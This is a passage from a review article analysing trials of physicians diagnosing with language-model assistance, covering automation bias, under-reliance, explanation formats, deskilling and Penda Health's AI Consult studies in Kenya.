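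Doctors scored 85% on average with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources. The paper gives the model's score alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results, with a median of 89.5%. The 90% is probably the rounded median, in which case 87% is the figure to compare with the doctors' averages. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), has the same scores and discrepancy. It also lists 41 attendings, which the published version corrects to 31.

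The two gains over conventional resources are not equally well supported, because the trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the average of the AI-second doctors' own first answers. The gap between that and the AI-first doctors' 85% is a difference between randomly assigned groups, although doctors who know they can revise an answer may put less effort into the first version. But the rise from 75% to 82% is a before-and-after difference in the same doctors, some of whom might have improved their answers on a second look without any AI.

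The AI-first doctors scored 3 points higher overall than the AI-second doctors, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). After the AI-second doctors saw the model's analysis, their score on these items rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. In 11 of those 12 cases, it fell by only one point.

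In the AI-second workflow, the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer. But its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's answer. Lopez and colleagues measured the same echoing in their experiments. This weakens the synthesis, because a diagnosis that the table attributes to both doctor and model may be one the model copied, which the doctor would mistake for independent agreement. In about 10% of AI-second cases, the model did not show the synthesis at all.

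Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to the collaborative design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. But more of the doctors in this trial were already using a language model at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the 2023 trial). The trial also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the effect of the synthesis from that of pasting in the full case or having more practice. The AI-first doctors did at least as well with the synthesis optional, which suggests it was not essential.

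### Certified software that saved time

Another trial, ALLIANCE, shows how much a second look can contribute. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted its primary paper to medRxiv in 2026, and it has not yet been peer reviewed. They gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three rheumatology cases from published reports. Half of the doctors could consult Prof. Valmed, a language model product that can be sold for medical use under European rules. The others could use any resource except language models, according to the registry entry on Syfrah.

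Doctors in both groups answered once before consulting anything and again afterwards. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports how often their leading diagnosis was correct.

| | Before | After | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Without the second row, the software would appear to have raised accuracy by 11 points. In Everett's study, the doctors who used AI second had already consulted their usual resources before giving their first answer, so a second look probably explains less of their gain.

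The software's accuracy explains why it did not help. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so a doctor who followed it could expect to do no better than one with a search engine. The software may have widened the differential. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's three candidates in 49.2% of cases with the software and 39.2% without it, but the difference was not significant. The trial used only three cases, all unusual diseases, so a different selection could have given a different result.

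Saving more than half the time at equal accuracy would be worthwhile if doctors remained cautious about the answer. In the software group, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. The control group was also overconfident, and the researchers reported signs of over-reliance on the software. A doctor who quickly reaches a wrong diagnosis and feels sure of it sees less reason to order the test that would correct it.

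Some of the same researchers had found a different pattern in medical students. In Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues' *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (2025), students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They took longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287. They may have spent the extra time weighing the model's suggestions, but the participants and tools differed too much between the trials to isolate the effect of time.

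### A simulated consultation

The doctors in the vignette trials worked from facts that somebody else had collected. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid collected the facts themselves by talking to virtual patients played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions and examinations. The assistant received only the conversation, so it might get no information about a symptom that the doctor never asked about.

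After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the doctor's three candidate diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (a difference of 12.3 percentage points, interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this result was less clear because the interval for the difference included zero. Consultations with the assistant lasted about 35 seconds longer.

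The comparison favoured the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. It shows that the assistant was better than having no reference, but not whether it was better than UpToDate. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so the virtual patients may have described their symptoms in wording that suited the assistant. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, as an affiliation, although the researchers published their data and code for others to check.

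The researchers also ran the assistant in the background during the unassisted consultations, which showed how often doctors made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for doctors who could not. Much of the agreement with wrong advice was therefore not caused by the advice, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice test the effect of that advice more directly.

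The assistant appeared to help most with hard cases. Doctors using it did 43.9 points better on the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points worse on the easiest. But the researchers rated a case as hard if the unassisted doctors in this study did badly on it, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. If three doctors happen to miss a moderately difficult diagnosis, the case counts as very hard, and the next doctor will probably do better with or without help. The true difference between hard and easy cases is probably smaller, and Cusacovich and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis.

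### Which doctors gain

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, compared doctors with different amounts of relevant knowledge. At a large hospital in Chengdu, they recruited seven doctors from each of four groups: doctors just out of residency, attendings in other specialties, attendings in haematology, and consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases three times: after reading the admission records, after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and after reading the model's reasoning. Every doctor saw the suggestions, so the study did not randomise access to the model.

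The junior doctors and the attendings from other specialties improved significantly, while the two groups of haematologists did not. The haematologists had started well ahead. After the suggestions, the differences between the groups were no longer significant, although groups of seven are too small to show that they had become equal. Reading the model's reasoning added no significant benefit, so the doctors seem to have gained mainly from being reminded of a disease.

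That benefit depended on the right disease being on the list. When the list left it out, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not help. The team tested one version, *o1-preview*, separately on 158 records, and it omitted the right disease about 30% of the time.

Results for stroke are similar. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, support from language models raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly.

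Seniority alone does not predict who benefits. Years of experience made no significant difference in Everett's trial, and in the 2023 trial neither residents nor attendings clearly gained. In Chengdu, experienced attendings from other specialties benefited, as the juniors did. This fits Elstein and Schwarz's finding that accuracy depends on how well a doctor knows the particular field. Doctors working outside their field have the most to gain from a list of suggestions, but they are also less able to notice what is missing from it.

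### Why the results differ

A doctor can gain from copying a model's answers only if the model does better than the doctor would alone. The last column below shows how much of that potential gain the assisted doctors achieved. In the 2023 trial, for example, GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, and the doctors who used it scored 2 points higher than those who didn't.

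| Trial | Conventional resources | With the model | Model alone | Share of potential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management | 34% | 41% | 42% | 88% |
| Everett, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| ALLIANCE | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | None available |

These shares are rough, since some rows use medians and others averages, but they separate two kinds of disappointing result. In ALLIANCE, the software had nothing to add on the leading diagnosis, so better training or a better interface could not have helped much. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 could have helped the doctors a great deal, but they used little of what it offered.

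The contrast between the 2023 trial and Everett's is the best evidence that workflow matters, because the cases, the marking scheme and the model's score were nearly the same. But these were separate trials, and their doctors differed in their experience with AI. Training could also matter, but none of these trials randomly assigned doctors to receive it. The choice of comparison also affects the measured gain, and the large gain in the Madrid simulation is probably partly due to doctors having no reference works.

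Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. Doctors could gain more from a stronger model, but they may not get its full benefit, as Wu and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 in their revised safety audit.

The high scores for models alone do not justify removing the doctor. Goh and colleagues point out that their vignettes did not test interviewing a patient or collecting data. Rubric scores are also hard to interpret. A gain of 6.8 percentage points in Everett's trial amounts to about 1.3 points out of 19, and no established method converts that into missed diagnoses or deaths. To measure those outcomes, researchers have to follow patients, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities.

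## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Suppose that a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients. The doctor gets 20 wrong and the model gets 10 wrong, and these errors include four patients whom both get wrong. The model's advice could therefore correct 16 of the doctor's errors, but it could also lead her to give up a correct diagnosis in six cases. If she accepts a share h of the helpful corrections and a share m of the harmful ones, the number of errors left is:

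errors left = 20 − 16h + 6m

| How the doctor responds | h | m | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts half of its corrections, good or bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Accepts few good corrections and most bad ones | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| Accepts most good corrections and few bad ones | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Copies the model every time | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A doctor who accepts 25% of the model's good advice and 80% of its bad advice (h = 0.25, m = 0.8) makes more errors than she would alone, even though the model makes half as many errors as she does. If she accepts good and bad advice at the same rate, the formula becomes 20 − 10h, which cannot fall below 10, the number of errors the model makes. For example, accepting half of each removes five errors, while copying the model would remove ten. She can therefore make fewer errors than the model only if she accepts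 its good advice more often than its bad advice.

Even a clinician who judged the advice perfectly (h = 1, m = 0) would make the four errors that she shares with the model. If both have chosen the same wrong diagnosis, their agreement will probably reassure her. If they have chosen different wrong diagnoses, the disagreement may prompt a second look, but she cannot fix the error by choosing between the two.

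Most trials of doctors working with a model report average scores, which combine the effects of h and m. To measure the effect of bad advice separately, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong. The most direct way to get them is to insert errors deliberately.

### Trials with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describe a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes.

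Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because both groups received unaltered advice on the other three vignettes. If the planted errors affected only the vignettes that contained them, the loss on those vignettes was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

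But automation bias does not explain all of this loss. The trial had no group without AI, and the control physicians received ordinary ChatGPT advice on the same three vignettes. Part of the gap therefore comes from help that only the control group received, rather than from correct diagnoses that the other group abandoned. Separating the two requires measuring how doctors perform without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it, so the harm is real, although the Pakistani trial cannot show how large it is.

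The planted errors were also far more frequent than the errors a good model makes. Doctors may become suspicious when every second answer is wrong, and they have less reason to stay alert when the rate is one in fifty.

### Who follows wrong advice

The clearest evidence on whether experience helps comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better after wrong suggestions, but they still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly,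 compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right.

A small study with a language model had a similar result. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents worked through written breast-imaging cases, and more advanced training strongly reduced automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the size of that effect is very uncertain with so few residents. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output. Doctors outside their own field also gain the most from a model's correct suggestions, so their h and m are both likely to be high.

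AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a radiology study whose researchers thought a reader's expertise could be a safeguard but could also anchor her interaction with the model. An expert who tells the model what she sees may steer it towards her own view.

Wrong advice can mislead clinicians whether they think it comes from an AI system or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

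Doctors can also miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed was 71% when the readers worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The result still matters for language models, because most of their severe errors in the safety audit by Wu and colleagues were omissions.

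### When doctors reject correct advice

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct machine advice. It attracts less attention than automation bias because the resulting error looks like an ordinary human mistake. Barone and colleagues count these missed corrections alongside the errors that a model induces, and argue that doctors should rely on AI selectively rather than trust it as much as possible or reject it out of habit.

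In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the same doctors. Their program, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering, and cites what it used. In this experiment it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their original choice.

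Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians accepted 64.3% of the helpful corrections (h) and 35.4% of the harmful ones (m). The table below shows counts derived from the paper's figures.

| Before seeing CORA's answer | Decisions | Still or newly wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA both right | 473 | 6 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 61 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 17 |
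| Physician and CORA both wrong | 44 | 44 |
| Total | 736 | 128 |

Physicians left 61 errors uncorrected by rejecting CORA's good advice, more than three times as many as they made by following its bad advice. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have made 92 errors instead of 128. They avoided 31 errors by keeping correct answers when CORA was wrong, but left more uncorrected by refusing its help. They corrected none of the 44 errors they shared with CORA.

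The study had no control group, so some of the 110 corrections might have come from thinking again rather than from the advice. That share is unlikely to be large, because a second look without good advice produced no corrections in the last row of the table.

Whether under-reliance or over-reliance does more harm depends on how the doctor and the model compare. In the opening example, raising h by 0.1 prevents 1.6 errors, while lowering m by 0.1 prevents only 0.6. As models improve, they offer more useful corrections and fewer harmful ones, so under-reliance accounts for more of the avoidable errors. However, this calculation counts all errors equally. One harmful correction that removes a cannot-miss diagnosis could matter more than several missed improvements to a treatment plan.

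### Whether explanations help doctors judge

The usual proposal for raising h without raising m is to have the model explain its diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

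The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over radiologists without a model, and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, a match means the radiologists' diagnosis was the same as the first entry. The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4 correct | Gain (95% interval) | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
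|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first entry) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians spot and override the model's mistakes. Comparing step-by-step reasoning with the list supports this, but comparing it with the bare diagnosis does not, because radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the bare-diagnosis group, partly because they accepted correct advice more often and partly because they received more of it. GPT-4's diagnoses were 5 points more accurate in the step-by-step format than in the bare one.

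Doctors in the step-by-step group accepted a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time with a correct explanation and 94.0% of the time with an incorrect one. If they had been using the explanations to judge the diagnosis, the incorrect ones should have made them more doubtful. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the text.

The team tried to account for differences in GPT-4's accuracy between the formats in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But format had no significant effect when the team kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction also removes cases in which the support made the most difference. Twenty cases are too few for either analysis to establish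 whether the format itself helped, and the 30% figure for wrong step-by-step advice comes from only four cases.

The high match rates for the list are a warning to doctors who ask a model for a differential as a safeguard. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the doctor stops thinking of others. However, a match does not prove that the list influenced the doctor. The list's first entry was wrong in seven cases, and in some of these the wrong diagnosis may be tempting with or without a model. Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors often gave the same wrong diagnosis as an assistant whose suggestions they could not see.

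In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer accepted 76.9% of its helpful corrections, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But they also accepted 65% (15 of 23) of its harmful corrections when they saw support, compared with 8% (2 of 25) when they did not.

When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, physicians saw support for CORA in 71% of the cases in which CORA was right and 48% of those in which it was wrong. Apparent support therefore multiplied the odds that CORA was right by only about 1.5 (the likelihood ratio), but physicians treated it as much stronger evidence. They also gave too much weight to its absence. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without apparent support, but physicians followed it in only about a quarter of the 75.

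The physicians' ratings may partly reflect persuasion, because a doctor who already half believes an answer may read its sources generously. An experiment that randomly attached relevant or irrelevant sources to answers would show how much the citations themselves affect the ratings.

Earlier work also suggests that explanations make doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis without improving their judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

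Sánchez hypothesizes that the reason is how difficult the advice is to check. A doctor can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking an open-ended diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. On this view, an explanation helps if it contains something that is easy to check. For example, if the explanation includes the claim that fluid from a painful knee contained urate crystals, the doctor can check the laboratory report. If a fluent argument contains no such detail, she can judge only how plausible it sounds, and it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

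### Tests of remedies

Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system. This gives them an independent opinion to compare with the model's, but there is little evidence that it protects against bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer first, yet they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Everett and colleagues randomised whether clinicians answered before or after consulting the AI, and found no advantage in answering first.

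Committing first may also increase under-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, in which general practitioners diagnosed computer-simulated patients. Suggestions given before the doctors had formed hypotheses improved their accuracy, while later suggestions made little difference. A trial that randomised the order and also planted errors could test whether the benefit of a lower m outweighs the harm of a lower h when clinicians commit first.

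There is better evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain the model is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

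Both groups in this trial received planted errors, so it does not show how physicians would have scored with sound advice and does not replicate the 2025 result. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for most of the benefit. A more serious concern is that the researchers wrote the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, and three other models could presumably recognise many of them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make it too, and the light would then be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A test that used the models' own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

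General warnings are easier to give, but they do not identify which advice is wrong. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, researchers told 42 physicians that the model's suggestions might be incomplete or incorrect and should be critically assessed. All of them received the warning, so the study cannot show whether it helped. A warning could do harm if it made doctors more cautious about all AI advice. In the opening example, lowering m from 0.2 to 0.1 but also h from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise the number of remaining errors from 6.8 to 11.

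The effect of training has not been properly tested either. Every participant in both Pakistani trials had taken an AI course, so the trials show that trained physicians can still be misled by wrong AI advice, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The paper notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

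Experience alone may not teach clinicians to catch an AI system's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, which gave them enough information to discover that the two groups responded equally well, but they struggled to learn this. Feedback in a clinic is usually slower and less clear, so doctors there may find it even harder to learn when a model is unreliable.

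### Loss of skill

A doctor can resist wrong advice only if she can still work out the answer herself. The main evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

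Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The result could have other explanations. The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use the software, and the two groups of patients came from different times of year. The mix of patients may also have changed, for example if doctors tended to switch the software on for those more likely to have adenomas. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and notes that it does not show whether any loss lasts or whether it reflects weaker skill or something else, such as less careful habits.

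The loss should also be weighed against the benefit. Similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 9 percentage points in one randomised trial and 14 in another while it was running. If both effects are real, patients benefit while the software is available but are worse off when it fails or their doctor moves to a clinic without it.

Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out a diagnosis, and Sánchez's search found no study that directly measured a loss of diagnostic reasoning after routine use of AI. Such a study would have to test how well doctors diagnose without AI, before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar doctors who had not used it.

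Another concern is that trainees may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that structured help from a model can improve trainees' immediate performance but reduce the number of hypotheses they generate themselves, though much of the literature behind this warning is opinion and surveys. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, compare two studies with different results. In one, students worked through cases with AI under supervision, as part of a real diagnostic workflow. In the other, which resembled an examination, learners did not benefit even from model answers that experts had verified. Ong and colleagues think fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge by removing the need to work the problem out.

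Sánchez cites a study in which clinical experts reviewed GPT-4's illness scripts for 184 diseases and judged 56.0% sufficient for teaching, 28.3% partly deficient and 15.8% inadequate. An experienced doctor can compare such a script with patients she remembers, but a student who has never seen the disease may learn a deficient one.

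## Trials and studies in working clinics

In a working clinic, unlike in a vignette trial, the clinician decides what to ask, examine and record, usually while other patients wait. Much of the evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see a clinical officer, who treats them without a doctor in the room. Clinical officers have completed three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

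### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient during care. In its first version, from February 2024, the clinician had to click a button to ask for advice, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a second version that runs in the background:

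1. The officer types notes into the electronic record. Whenever she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything recorded so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers.
2. A fixed prompt gives GPT-4o a summary of the relevant guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and examples of mild and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
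3. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before going on, although she can still leave her decision as it was.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom a clinician had diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count already in the patient's record showed a low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, but nobody had acted on it. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia.

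The difficult part of the design was deciding when to interrupt clinicians, who start to ignore alerts when they see too many. Early versions gave a red alert for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The difference probably comes from two swapped digits in the size of the AI group, which is 20,589 in the paper and 20,859 in OpenAI's announcement.

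A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). Based on the paper's other figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. The tool therefore prevented roughly one treatment error for every 14 visits.

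In February, the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Clinicians who could see the tool's alerts were leaving about as many red-alert problems unresolved as clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the software faster, appointed experienced users as coaches and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered.

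OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, chose the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Several authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits the influence of these interests but does not replace an independent trial.

The raters also saw only the notes, a limitation that hiding the groups from them cannot correct. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in history-taking errors, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. The raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (an agreement coefficient of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance), but such random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create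 one.

Over the study, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers suspect in colonoscopy. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that trigger fewer red alerts. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off.

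The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Among those who answered a phone call eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to measure patient outcomes. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The team enrolled 9,691 patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and counted each patient in the group of the officer who treated them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

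The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the events reported in these calls. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew whether a patient's officer had used the tool.

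Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely reason is that the two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or more likely to return, the raw comparison partly reflects this difference in mix. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse the direction of the result.

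| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 18 of 600 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 800 (1.5%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

In this example, patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group looks worse overall because more of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The trial's results fit this pattern, with estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favouring AI Consult, so the adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison. Michigan Public describes this ratio as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead because the AI group had eight more failures and the decrease appears only after adjustment.

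If treatment fails in 2% of patients without the tool, the ends of the interval, odds ratios of 0.55 and 1.08, correspond to about 9 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and about 2 more. The team had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and the interval just excludes an effect that large. A second, Bayesian analysis gave a slightly wider range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more. A modest benefit, no effect and a very small harm all remain possible, but larger effects are unlikely.

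Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare usefully, at 14 with the tool and 17 without it. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to AI Consult, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

### Why better plans need not change 14-day outcomes

The physician panel also rated 2,000 of the visits. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes, but their patients did not clearly do better.

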